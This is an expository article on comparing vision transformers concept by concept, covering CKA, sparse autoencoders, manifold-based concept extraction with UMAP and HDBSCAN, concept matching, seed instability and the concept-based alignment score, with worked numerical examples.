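# Comparing vision transformers concept by concept

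## What is compared, and what a single similarity score leaves out

A vision transformer is a neural network that processes an image as a sequence of small square patches, much as a language model processes text as a sequence of words. Developers use these networks to classify and search images, outline objects, estimate depth, and provide visual input to systems that also process text. Many published models have nearly identical architectures and differ mainly in how they were trained. Benchmark accuracy does not show whether these models encode the same visual information. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) points out that two models can perform equally well even when their internals differ markedly.

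Researchers compare vision transformers by their representations, the vectors that a model computes for its inputs at a given layer. Alignment is the degree to which two representations organise the same inputs in the same way. (This sense is unrelated to whether an AI system follows human intentions.) Standard measures of alignment return one number per pair of representations. A concept-by-concept comparison breaks that number down into individual visual features, such as stripes, wheels or open sky, and separates the features that both models encode from those that only one encodes.

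### From an image to a table of vectors

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, and most later models keep its design with small changes. The network divides an image into square patches. For example, a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, and each patch is a list of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A learned matrix maps each list to a vector of fixed width, called a patch token. The network puts one more vector, the CLS token (short for "class"), at the front of the sequence. This token belongs to no region of the image and collects information about the whole. The network then adds a learned position vector to every token. At the start of training, the position vectors carry no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the network has to learn from data which patches are neighbours.

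The 197 tokens now pass through a stack of layers. ViT-Base, a common size, has 12 layers and tokens of width 768 (that this equals the number of pixel values in a patch is a coincidence). If z stands for the tokens entering a layer, the layer computes

z′ = MSA(LN(z)) + z

z″ = MLP(LN(z′)) + z′

and hands z″ to the next layer. LN rescales each token to a standard range. MSA, multi-head self-attention, lets every token take in a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens, with weights that depend on their contents. MLP is a small two-layer network that processes each token separately. Because each step adds its result to what was already there, a layer revises the tokens and does not rebuild them from nothing.

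Self-attention is the only step in which tokens exchange information. A patch token starts as a description of 256 pixels and gains context through attention, so in a late layer the vector for a patch of fur may depend on the whole dog. The CLS token starts as the same vector for every image, so all its image-specific information comes from the patches through attention. After the last layer, a classifier uses the CLS token as a summary of the image to predict a label.

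To compare two models, a researcher picks a layer and a kind of token in each, runs the same n inputs through both, and stacks each model's vectors as the rows of a matrix. Matching rows in the two matrices then belong to the same input. The columns need not correspond, and there may be more of them in one matrix than in the other because the models can differ in width.

### How training methods differ

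Much of what the vectors encode depends on the training objective rather than the architecture. The same few objectives recur throughout the literature on concept comparison.

In supervised classification, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues used, a classifier attached to the final CLS token must predict a human-assigned label. The usual dataset is ImageNet, with 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes.

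Image-text training replaces labels with captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. In a batch of N pairs, training pulls the vectors of the N true pairs together and pushes those of the N² − N false combinations apart. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) trained SigLIP toward the same goal in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, but their loss classifies each combination separately as true or false, without comparing it with others in the batch.

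Self-supervised training uses only images. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) describes one such method, DINO, as self-distillation. Two copies of a network receive different crops of one image, and the "student" copy has to match the output of the "teacher" copy, whose weights are a running average of the student's. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) added a task in which the student has to match the teacher's output at patches missing from the student's input, and was trained on 142 million curated images. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) has 7 billion parameters and corrects a decline in the quality of patch tokens that occurs over long training runs in models larger than ViT-Large.

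*Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduces the masked autoencoder (MAE), which is also self-supervised but has a different target. It removes 75% of an image's patches, encodes the rest, and uses a small decoder to reconstruct the missing pixels. Only the encoder is kept after training.

There are reasons to expect these objectives to produce different features. Caron and colleagues argue that a label often reduces a rich image to one category out of a few thousand, and Oquab and colleagues make a similar complaint about captions, which only approximate what an image contains. Training by reconstruction favours features that help to predict pixels, whether or not they help to name the object. The accuracy figures are consistent with this. A ViT-Large trained as an MAE reached 84.9% on ImageNet when He and colleagues adjusted all its weights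 on labelled images, but 73.5% when they froze the network and trained only a linear classifier on its output. The smaller ViT-Base that Caron and colleagues trained with DINO reached 78.2% on the frozen, linear test. Class information seems easier to extract from DINO's representation than from MAE's, though the two experiments differ in more than the objective, and neither figure identifies the visual features responsible.

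### Linear CKA and a score of two thirds

The best-known scalar similarity measure is centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for neural networks. A survey from 2025, *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), counts it among the most widely used. Let X and Y be the two matrices described above, with the mean of every column subtracted. Linear CKA is

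CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. Each entry of YᵀX is, up to a constant, the covariance between one column of Y and one column of X, so the numerator adds up squared covariances over all pairs of columns. The denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

The same numerator also equals the overlap between XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which are tables of how similar every input is to every other input within each model. CKA is high when images that lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other, and computing it doesn't require matching the columns of X to those of Y.

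Kornblith and colleagues chose CKA because rotating a representation, or multiplying all of it by one constant, doesn't change the score. Stretching some directions more than others does change it, which they wanted because the directions in which a representation varies most recur across networks and carry useful information. They also proved that a measure unaffected by every invertible linear transformation gives the same value for any two full-rank representations with at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, which makes it useless for wide layers. In their tests, CKA could find the corresponding layers of networks trained from different random starting points, where older measures failed.

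A small example shows what the number leaves out. Let a, b, c, d and e be independent features with mean 0 and variance 1. Model X encodes a, b and c, one per column. Model Y encodes a, b and d, and model Z encodes b, c and e. Divide every product by n, so that the entries become covariances. XᵀX is then the three-by-three identity matrix, with ‖XᵀX‖ = √3, and the same holds for Y and Z. YᵀX has a 1 for a, a 1 for b, and zeros elsewhere, so ‖YᵀX‖² = 2, and

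CKA(X, Y) = 2 / (√3 · √3) = 2/3.

X and Z also share two features, b and c, and CKA(X, Z) is also 2/3. But Y lacks c, while Z lacks a. If c responds to wheels and a to stripes, Z is the better replacement for X in a system that spots vehicles, which can't be inferred from the two scores because they are equal.

The problem is worse when features have unequal variances. Suppose a has a standard deviation of 3 in both X and Y, and everything else stays the same. CKA(X, Y) rises to 82/83, about 0.99, and CKA(X, Z) falls to about 0.13, even though each pair still shares exactly two features out of three. A feature's contribution grows with the square of its variance, so the score now mostly reflects whether the other model has a. A visually important feature with small variance can be absent from the other model and barely change the score.

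### Concepts, dictionaries and sparse autoencoders

The features in the example were known in advance, but in a real model researchers have to find them. Looking at single columns of the matrix is unreliable, because one column can respond to several unrelated things and one visual feature can be spread over many columns. Researchers instead look for concepts, which are recurring structures in a representation that respond to a common visual feature. A concept may be a direction, a subspace spanned by several directions, a cluster of vectors, or a manifold (a low-dimensional curved surface inside the 768-dimensional space). Researchers disagree about which of these is right. Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2024) use manifolds in *Beyond Scalars* because they consider linearity a strong assumption that is hard to verify. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for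 Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, assume that concepts are directions, as most of the field does.

When concepts are directions, a dictionary is a set of concept vectors that combine to approximate a model's representations. Kondapaneni and colleagues write this as A ≈ UW, where A is the matrix of representations, with one row per input. Each row of W is a concept vector, and each row of U gives the coefficient of every concept for one input. If the row of U for an image patch is (2, 0, 0.5), the patch's representation is roughly twice the first concept vector plus half the third. The concepts come without names, so researchers name each one by looking at the images with the largest coefficients for it.

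When concepts are clusters or manifolds, there are no concept vectors to multiply by coefficients and add up, so a membership score replaces the coefficient. This score measures how strongly an input belongs to a concept and ranges from 0 to 1, whereas a dictionary coefficient has no upper limit. For example, a patch from a zebra's flank might score 0.8 for stripes and 0.1 for fur. Vielhaben and colleagues interpret such scores as probabilities.

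The most common tool for learning a dictionary is now the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns a large set of concept vectors and describes each representation by a few of them. Leaving out constant offsets, it works in three steps on a representation x:

h = xE,  z = TopK(h),  x̂ = zW

The encoder E gives every concept a score. The TopK rule keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero; with k = 2, the scores (0.2, 3.1, −0.4, 1.7, 0.9) become (0, 3.1, 0, 1.7, 0). The decoder W, or dictionary, then adds up the concept vectors weighted by these scores, here 3.1 times the second plus 1.7 times the fourth. Training adjusts E and W to minimise the reconstruction loss, the average of ‖x − x̂‖² over many inputs. Dhimoila and colleagues use a variant called BatchTopK, which keeps the largest scores across a whole batch, so a busy image can have more active concepts than a plain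 one.

An SAE usually has many more concepts than the representation has columns. Without the TopK rule, a dictionary this large could reconstruct each vector in infinitely many ways, most of them meaningless. The rule enforces sparsity by allowing only a few concepts per input, in the hope that the SAE will learn concepts that recur in the data. A low reconstruction loss does not prove that it has learned such concepts.

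### Pairing up two lists of concepts

Two models analysed separately yield two lists of concepts in arbitrary order. Suppose each list has three entries, and that comparing their scores over the same inputs gives the following distances, where 0 would mean that two concepts behave identically:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| **A2** | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| **A3** | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

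Repeatedly pairing the two closest remaining concepts does not always give the smallest total distance. Here it pairs A1–B1, then A3–B3, which leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 1.20. Pairing A1–B2, A2–B1 and A3–B3 lowers the total to 0.85, because B1 is the only good partner for A2, while A1 is almost as close to B2 as to B1.

The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total without trying every possibility. It subtracts each row's smallest entry from that row (0.10, 0.20 and 0.50), then each column's smallest remaining entry from that column (0, 0.05 and 0). Every complete pairing uses each row and column exactly once, so these subtractions lower all totals by the same amount and don't change which pairing has the smallest. The table now has zeros at A1–B1, A1–B2, A2–B1 and A3–B3. No entry is negative, so a complete pairing made only of zeros has the smallest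 possible total. The only such pairing is A1–B2, A2–B1 and A3–B3. In larger tables, these subtractions may not produce enough zeros for a complete pairing, and the algorithm then adjusts rows and columns further until they do.

Vielhaben and colleagues use it to pair concepts from DINO with concepts from MAE. The pairing alone does not show that a concept is shared. A3 and B3 are paired at a distance of 0.50 only because no closer partner was available for either, so each pair's distance needs to be checked separately. If one model has a single concept for dogs and another has separate concepts for muzzles and paws, a one-to-one pairing can link the dog concept to only one of those two.

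### Three ways to compare concepts

The literature has three approaches, and each suits a different question. One is to extract concepts from each model separately and then match them, which shows which structures both models formed independently. Vielhaben and colleagues take this approach, and their concept-based alignment score also has an overall value comparable to CKA's. A concept without a close match may be model-specific, meaning that it is found in only one of the models compared.

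One model can contain the information in another model's concept without having a matching concept of its own. For example, if one model has a concept c and another has two concepts that respond to c + d and c − d, each of the two correlates with c at only about 0.71. Neither is an exact counterpart of c, but half their sum is c. Kondapaneni and colleagues' method, RSVC, can detect such cases. It extracts concepts from one model and tests how well a linear regression can predict their coefficients from the other model's representation. This is meant to test whether the other model contains the information in any arrangement. Even a good prediction does not show whether that model treats c as a unit.

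The remaining approach, used by Universal SAEs, learns one dictionary for all the models together. Concept 57 is then meant to be the same concept in every model, so no matching is needed. This approach can be used to study whether one dictionary can describe every model, and which entries each model uses. An entry that all of them use is a universal concept, but only for the models, images and method studied. Dhimoila and colleagues expect shared entries because they assume a form of the Platonic representation hypothesis, according to which independently trained models recover the same underlying concepts. Training also favors shared concepts, because a concept that helps reconstruct several models' activations reduces the loss more than an equally strong concept that helps reconstruct only one model's. A dictionary of limited size may well therefore leave out some of what is peculiar to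 each model.

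## Extracting concepts from each model

Comparing two models concept by concept requires a list of concepts from each, and these lists depend on the extraction method as well as the models. If a method splits "wheel" into five concepts in only one model, the lists will differ even if both models encode wheels equally well. Choosing a method largely means choosing what shape to assume a concept has in representation space.

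### Directions, subspaces, clusters and manifolds

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) writes several common methods as one problem. Each method approximates the representations A as coefficients U times concept vectors W, and the methods differ in the rules they place on U and W. KMeans, a clustering algorithm, gives each input exactly one concept, with a coefficient of 1. Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the concept vectors to be perpendicular. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers in U or W. An SAE limits how many concepts can be active at once. None of these rules comes from the model under study, and a rule that doesn't fit the representation distorts the coefficients.

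Suppose a model encodes stripes along a vector u and fur along a vector v of the same length, at an angle of 60°, and that the two features vary independently with equal variance. PCA's directions must be perpendicular, so it returns the directions of u + v and u − v instead of u and v. Along u + v, a patch with stripes and no fur gets the same coefficient as a patch with fur and no stripes. An SAE's directions don't have to be perpendicular, so it can use u and v themselves.

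Both PCA and SAEs still treat a concept as one direction along which only the strength varies. This fails if, for example, the model encodes cars on a circle, where a car seen at angle θ lies at (cos θ, sin θ). The concept vector (1, 0) then gives a coefficient of 1 to a car facing the camera, 0.5 to one turned by 60°, and 0 to one seen from the side. All three are equally cars, so the coefficient mixes up how strongly the concept is present with which way the car faces. An SAE with non-negative coefficients needs at least three concept vectors to reach every point on this circle, and someone who reads its concepts one at a time will find three kinds of car.

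*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Bluecher and Strodthoff, 2023) lets a concept span several directions. A two-dimensional subspace contains the whole circle of cars. If membership is the length of an input's projection onto that subspace, every car gets the same value. But a subspace is flat, passes through the origin and has no edge. If vans lie in the same plane, on a circle three times as large, they score three times as high on the car concept as cars do.

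KMeans looks for groups of vectors instead of directions. It places a fixed number of centres, assigns every vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its group, and repeats. This works well for round groups of similar size, but it can misassign vectors when a group is stretched. Suppose concept A is stretched along a line from 0 to 10, with its centre at 5, and concept B is a compact group around 12. A vector at 9.5 belongs to A, but KMeans assigns it to B because it lies 4.5 from A's centre and only 2.5 from B's. If membership is proportional to one over the distance, the vector scores 0.36 for A and 0.64 for B. The next round makes this worse, because the misassigned vectors pull B's centre towards A.

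In *Beyond Scalars*, Vielhaben and colleagues define a concept as a curved manifold and find it by following regions of any shape where vectors lie close together. This approach assumes that vectors are dense along a concept and sparse between concepts. If many images fall between wolves and huskies, the two can merge into one concept. A rare concept may not be dense enough to be found.

Clusters and manifolds, unlike directions, also have trouble with vectors that combine several concepts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) points out that the classical methods for finding manifolds place each vector on a single one. Bhalla and colleagues consider representations that add together one point from each of several manifolds. If the vector for a patch of striped fur is a stripe part plus a fur part, points that cover the data well represent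 combinations such as "striped fur". They prove, for two manifolds in perpendicular subspaces, that no such point can lie close to the first manifold unless the second passes near the origin. Their proof concerns dictionaries made of points, but clustering whole vectors has the same difficulty. Membership scores that add up to at most 1 don't solve this, because a patch with clear stripes and clear fur can't score 1 for both.

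### From tokens to curved concepts

*Beyond Scalars* uses non-linear multi-dimensional concept discovery (NLMCD). It takes a set of vectors from one layer, maps them into fewer dimensions, looks for dense groups there, and scores every vector against every group.

Vielhaben and colleagues use 315,770 pooled tokens from 25% of ImageNet, about one per image. Pooling combines several tokens into one vector, which keeps the computation manageable but loses detail, since a vector that combines dog and grass tokens may end up between the two concepts.

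The mapping uses UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection), which tries to preserve which vectors are neighbours and gives up on preserving large distances. UMAP links each vector i to its 30 nearest neighbours, and gives the link to neighbour j the weight

w = exp(−(d − ρ) / σ)

where d is the distance between i and j, and ρ is the distance from i to its closest neighbour. UMAP adjusts σ separately for each vector until the weights of its 30 links add up to log₂ 30, about 4.9. It then places all the vectors in a new space, pulling linked vectors together and pushing randomly chosen pairs apart, until closeness in the new space reproduces the weights as well as it can.

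UMAP reduces the vectors from 768 dimensions to 50. In 768 dimensions, distances between vectors tend to become similar, which makes dense regions hard to identify. Two dimensions would suit a plot but would make UMAP split or overlap structures that need more dimensions. UMAP uses 30 neighbours. Using fewer would preserve finer detail but could break one concept into fragments, while a larger number would merge small concepts into larger ones. The minimum distance, 0.01, controls how tightly vectors may pack in the new space. A small value produces compact groups with clear gaps, which helps clustering but can exaggerate weak boundaries.

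UMAP sets σ separately for each vector, so a vector in a sparse region gets links as strong as those of a vector in a crowded one. This evens out some of the differences in density that the clustering algorithm relies on in the next step.

That algorithm is HDBSCAN, a hierarchical form of density-based clustering. It first gives every vector a core distance, the distance to its 20th nearest neighbour (the "min samples" setting), which is small in dense regions. It then replaces the ordinary distance between vectors a and b with

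r(a, b) = max(core(a), core(b), d(a, b)).

Two vectors that lie 0.2 apart, with core distances of 0.5 and 0.3, now count as 0.5 apart. This puts isolated vectors farther from all the others, so a few of them are less likely to link two dense groups. Raising min samples makes such links even less likely and causes more vectors to be labeled as noise.

HDBSCAN connects all vectors whose new distance is below a threshold, and lowers the threshold step by step. One large group gradually breaks up. A break counts as a split into two groups only if both parts have at least 50 vectors, the minimum cluster size. Otherwise the smaller part simply drops out. With λ = 1/threshold, the persistence of a group is

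persistence = Σ (λ_out − λ_start)

summed over its vectors, where λ_start is the value at which the group forms and λ_out the value at which a vector leaves it or the group splits. HDBSCAN selects the non-overlapping groups with the largest total persistence. For example, a group of 200 vectors that forms at λ = 1 and splits at λ = 1.5 has a persistence of 200 × 0.5 = 100. If its two halves both last until λ = 3, they have a combined persistence of 2 × 100 × 1.5 = 300, and HDBSCAN keeps the halves.

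Unlike KMeans, this procedure doesn't require choosing the number of concepts in advance, so two models can have lists of different lengths. But the minimum cluster size limits how rare a concept can be. A quarter of ImageNet contains about 325 images per class, so with one vector per image, a feature specific to one class has to appear in roughly 15% of that class's images to reach the minimum of 50 vectors. A lower minimum would admit rarer concepts, but also more clusters that arise by chance in the sample.

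### Membership scores

At this stage each vector belongs to one group or to none. Vielhaben and colleagues convert these assignments into graded scores based on how far a vector is from a group's exemplars and how long it stays connected to the group as the threshold falls. The exemplars are the vectors in the densest parts of a group, which stay in it longest. A curved group has exemplars along its whole length, which solves the problem with concept A above. With exemplars at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the vector at 9.5 is 0.5 from the nearest one, so its score for A rises from 0.36 to 0.83.

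The usual soft-clustering procedure for HDBSCAN, in its basic form, works as follows. Let d_c be the distance from a vector to the nearest exemplar of group c, and h_c the value of λ at which the vector separates from c. Let Λ be the largest value of λ that the vector's own group reaches. The two parts are

D_c = (1/d_c) / Σ_j (1/d_j)  and  S_c = Λ / (Λ − h_c)

and the membership score is

m_c = p · D_c S_c / Σ_j D_j S_j,  with p = h_max / Λ

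where h_max is the largest of the vector's values h_c. The factor p estimates how likely the vector is to belong to any group at all.

For example, a vector might have distances of 1 and 3 to groups A and B, with separation values h_A = 4 and h_B = 1, and Λ = 5. The distance parts are 0.75 and 0.25, and the persistence parts are 5 and 1.25. Their products are 3.75 and 0.31, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.92 and 0.08. Multiplying by p = 4/5 gives final scores of 0.74 for A and 0.06 for B. The remaining 0.20 is the estimated probability that the vector is noise.

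All these distances are measured in the 50-dimensional UMAP space. If UMAP misplaces a vector, that vector's scores will also be wrong, and the formulas won't reveal the error.

### Do neighbouring layers come out as neighbours?

Nobody has a list of a vision transformer's true concepts to check the extracted ones against, so Vielhaben and colleagues test the method indirectly, on the layers of a single model. Each layer only revises the tokens it receives, so layer 6 should resemble layer 5 or layer 7 more than layer 2 or layer 11. They extract concepts from every layer and compare all pairs of layers with their concept-based alignment score, which summarises how well two sets of concepts agree. They then count how often a layer aligns best with one of its neighbours.

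On patch tokens, NLMCD beats KMeans by about one layer in two of the four models and ties with it in the other two. The gap is larger on CLS tokens. In a 12-layer network, a difference of one layer changes the success rate by about 8 percentage points, which is weak evidence for preferring manifolds on patch tokens. The CLS result is stronger evidence, but most questions about stripes, wheels or ears are about patches.

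The test is also rather easy to pass. Neighbouring layers are similar in so many ways that a method could identify them even if its concepts corresponded to nothing a person would recognise. So although the test can expose a bad method, passing it doesn't establish that the concepts are right.

The published abstract claims an advantage for manifolds over "linear baselines", but offers only as a hypothesis the idea that manifolds fit the geometry better. Calling it a hypothesis suits the evidence. Vielhaben and colleagues did not include an SAE in the comparison, so their test doesn't show whether NLMCD is better or worse than the tool most other researchers now use.

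### Noise, poor embeddings and repeated runs

HDBSCAN labels a large share of the vectors as noise. Some may represent images that have little in common with others, but vectors in sparse parts of a real concept get the same label. The graded scores reduce this problem, since a vector just outside a group can still have a moderate score for it. But a comparison based on these concepts still mostly describes the dense parts of each representation, and the share left out may differ between the two models.

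UMAP also works less well on some representations than on others. Vielhaben and colleagues find that it embeds the late layers of the supervised model poorly. A representation can therefore seem to have weak concept structure because UMAP failed to preserve it. This complicates any conclusion about how supervision affects concepts, because the distortion affects the model with the most supervision, in the layers closest to its output.

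Finally, UMAP makes random choices, so two runs on the same vectors don't give exactly the same concepts. Agreement between repeated runs was near 0.84. Some of the disagreement between two models must therefore come from the extraction method. Before calling a concept model-specific, a researcher needs to check at least that it reappears when the extraction is repeated.

### Sparse autoencoders and the random seed

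SAEs avoid the UMAP step, but they have a similar problem. Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured it on language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 concepts, on the output of one MLP in the small model Pythia 160M. They used the same data in the same order for both SAEs and changed only the random seed for the starting weights.

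They used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the concepts, once by the cosine similarity of their encoder weights and once by that of their decoder weights. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) A concept counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the concepts passed. For SAEs with 131,000 concepts on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. The similarities fell into two distinct groups, one high and one low, which makes the cut-off less arbitrary.

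Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched concepts only slowly. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the concepts in a given SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Paulo and Belrose found that many of these unmatched concepts have a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another SAE responded to fragments inside longer, often non-English words. A single SAE therefore misses concepts that another would have found.

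Paulo and Belrose found that overlap between seeds fell when they increased the number of concepts in the SAE or the number active at once, and rose with longer training. SAEs that enforce sparsity by penalizing the size of the coefficients agreed better than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of small SAEs of this kind on GPT-2 had reported more than 90% overlap. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss function's many local minima, which cause training to stop at different solutions from different starting points. They doubt that a complete and unique list of concepts exists, and recommend treating an SAE's concepts as one useful way to divide up the representation.

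Fel and colleagues report a comparable problem in vision. They trained SAEs and older dictionary methods on ImageNet representations from several networks, four times each with different seeds. They then paired the concept vectors of two runs with the Hungarian algorithm and measured stability as the average cosine similarity between them. These are their results on DINOv2 with 2,000 concepts. JumpReLU is another type of SAE, which keeps every score above a learned threshold, and RA-SAE is the variant that Fel and colleagues propose.

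| Method | Variance explained | Stability between runs |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with coefficient penalty | 83.9% | 0.710 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 89.9% | 0.539 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 |
| RA-SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 |

The two SAE types that reconstruct best, TopK and JumpReLU, are the least stable. Fel and colleagues suggest, as a first approximation, that a stability of about 0.5 means half the concepts survive a change of seed and the other half are new. But stability is an average, and it could also be about 0.5 if every concept had shifted by a moderate angle. Paulo and Belrose's data contain two distinct groups, which makes Fel and colleagues' interpretation plausible, but those data come from language models.

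An unstable dictionary produces false differences between two vision transformers. With one TopK SAE per model, some concepts will have no match in the other model only because the two SAE training runs produced different dictionaries. Comparing two SAEs trained on the same model gives a baseline for how often this happens.

### Tying the dictionary to the data

*Archetypal SAE* addresses this problem by restricting where concept vectors can lie. In an ordinary SAE, they can point anywhere, including in directions that no real image produces. Fel and colleagues require every concept vector to be a weighted average of actual representations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. This keeps the vectors within the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex region that contains all of it.

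Learning one weight for every concept and every token would be impossible with 250 million tokens. They therefore run KMeans first, and build the concept vectors from its 32,000 centres. But a centre is itself an average, so the most extreme representations lie outside the region that the centres span, and the SAE reconstructs them badly. The relaxed version, RA-SAE, adds a small correction:

W = PC + R,  with the size of R at most δ

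C contains the centres, each row of P contains the weights for one concept, and R contains the corrections. For instance, a concept vector may be 0.6 times one centre plus 0.4 times another, plus a short vector that moves it slightly outside the hull. At δ = 0 the constraint is strict. As δ grows, the dictionary becomes more flexible but less closely tied to the data. The table shows that RA-SAE reconstructs nearly as well as a TopK SAE and has much higher stability.

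Fel and colleagues also tested whether the concepts are more accurate. They made 12 sets of synthetic images, each a collage of four objects such as gems, and gave every dictionary as many concepts as there were kinds of object. They measured how accurately the best single concept predicted whether a given object was present. On the supervised ViT, the average accuracy was 0.77 for KMeans, 0.83 for a TopK SAE and 0.96 for RA-SAE. This is strong evidence, although real photographs don't have a known, small number of objects.

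Another test measured how closely the concept vectors align with the directions a classifier uses for its classes. With 32,000 concepts on the ViT, the alignment was 0.29 for TopK and 0.50 for RA-SAE with δ = 1. On ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, RA-SAE with δ = 1 did worse than TopK with 512 or 1,000 concepts and far better with 32,000. So δ has to suit the size of the dictionary for RA-SAE to improve on TopK.

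There are also two reasons to discount part of the gain in stability. First, the published pseudocode starts the dictionary from the KMeans centres whatever the seed. If all runs use the same centres, some of their agreement may come from that. Second, RA-SAE's concept vectors are more alike than TopK's. On DINOv2, their strongest common direction accounts for about 17% of their total squared length, against 0.7% for TopK (each figure is one divided by the "stable rank" that Fel and colleagues report), so even badly paired vectors will have some similarity. Fel and colleagues regard the low rank as a sign of useful structure, which it may be, but a comparison with random pairings would show how much of the 0.927 depends on it.

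### Several concepts for one curve

If a concept is curved, SAEs trained from different seeds may learn different concept vectors even when each has learned the concept correctly. Three vectors can cover the circle of cars from the earlier example at 0°, 120° and 240°, or equally well at 60°, 180° and 300°. Matching the two sets vector by vector would find no good pairs, though both describe the same circle. Bhalla and colleagues offer this as one explanation for the instability of SAEs, and they examined in detail how SAEs handle curves.

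They distinguish three outcomes. In capture, the same small group of concepts is active for every point on the manifold, and the group's vectors span the subspace that contains the manifold. In shattering, different concepts are active on different parts of the manifold, with little overlap. In dilution, many redundant concepts are active at once, and no small group accounts for the whole manifold. To see when each occurs, they built artificial data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, and trained TopK SAEs with different limits on the number of active concepts. Capture was best at around four active concepts and got worse with fewer or more. Each data point was also a mix of four shapes, but for a real model the corresponding number is unknown.

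They then trained five types of SAE on one layer of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, and tested them on concepts with a continuous range, such as temperature, colour, age and the days of the week. In the model's representation, the days form a circle and the years a helix. With every SAE type, reconstructing such a shape took many more concepts than the shape has dimensions, which is dilution, and single concepts responded only to parts of it. For the years, some concepts responded to the last digit and so became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

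When Bhalla and colleagues compared different SAEs with each other, individual concepts again corresponded poorly. The SAEs agreed strongly when the comparison was restricted to points on one manifold and used the activity of all the concepts together. Bhalla and colleagues note that this was partly to be expected, because an SAE that reconstructs its input well has to preserve the input's geometry somewhere in its coefficients. The agreement still supports their explanation of instability, at least for a language model. They did not test vision transformers, and they chose concepts that obviously vary along a scale, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement between SAEs on images has the same cause.

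Bhalla and colleagues also tried to find the groups of concepts that belong together without knowing the shapes in advance. Grouping concepts by the similarity of their vectors worked poorly, because neighbouring stretches of a curve can have quite different directions. They got better results by modelling which concepts are active together and which exclude each other, after allowing for how often each is active on its own. This recovered the groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found an unexpected one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. They call the grouping a workaround, because a concept that responds to several unrelated things blurs the pattern of which concepts are active together.

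## Scoring agreement and splitting it into pairs of concepts

Vielhaben and colleagues' concept-based alignment (CBA) compares how the two models treat pairs of inputs. It does not compare membership scores column by column, because the models' lists of concepts have no common order and may differ in length. If each model gives the two patches in a pair similar scores, the models agree about that pair, whatever the concepts are and however many each model has.

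### Counting pairs of patches

CBA generalises the Rand index, which Rand published in 1971 as a way to compare two groupings of the same objects. Suppose two models sort six patches as follows:

| Model | Groups |
|---|---|
| A | {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} |
| B | {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5}, {6} |

Six patches form 15 pairs. Both models group patch 1 with 2 and patch 3 with 4, and both keep another ten pairs apart. They disagree about the remaining three pairs, because only A groups 5 with 6 and only B groups 5 with 3 and with 4. The Rand index is the share of pairs on which the models agree, here 12/15 = 0.8. The names and order of the groups don't affect it.

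Ten of the twelve agreements are pairs that both models put in different groups. With more and smaller groups, such pairs soon make up nearly all of the index.

### From groups to graded scores

The Rand index applies only when every input belongs to exactly one group, but membership scores are graded. An early extension could compare a graded grouping only with an all-or-nothing reference. *A Fuzzy Variant of the Rand Index for Comparing Clustering Structures* (Hüllermeier and Rifqi, 2009) removed this restriction, which matters here because both models have graded scores and neither is the reference. *Comparing Fuzzy Partitions* (Hüllermeier, Rifqi and colleagues, 2012) extended the approach to related measures, and CBA builds on this work.

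The generalisation replaces "together or apart" with a distance. Let a(i, c) be the score of input i on concept c of model A. The distance between inputs i and j in model A is

D_A(i, j) = ½ Σ_c |a(i, c) − a(j, c)|

and D_B(i, j) is the same for model B. With N inputs there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and CBA is one minus the average difference between the two distances:

CBA(A, B) = 1 − 2/(N(N − 1)) · Σ_{i<j} |D_A(i, j) − D_B(i, j)|

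For example, suppose model A has concepts for stripes and fur, and gives a zebra patch the scores (0.8, 0.1) and a horse patch (0.1, 0.8). The distance between the patches in A is ½(0.7 + 0.7) = 0.7. If model B gives them (0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.6), their distance in B is 0.3, and the pair adds 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 to the sum. With all-or-nothing scores, two inputs have distance 0 if they are in the same group and 1 if they are in different groups, so CBA equals the Rand index.

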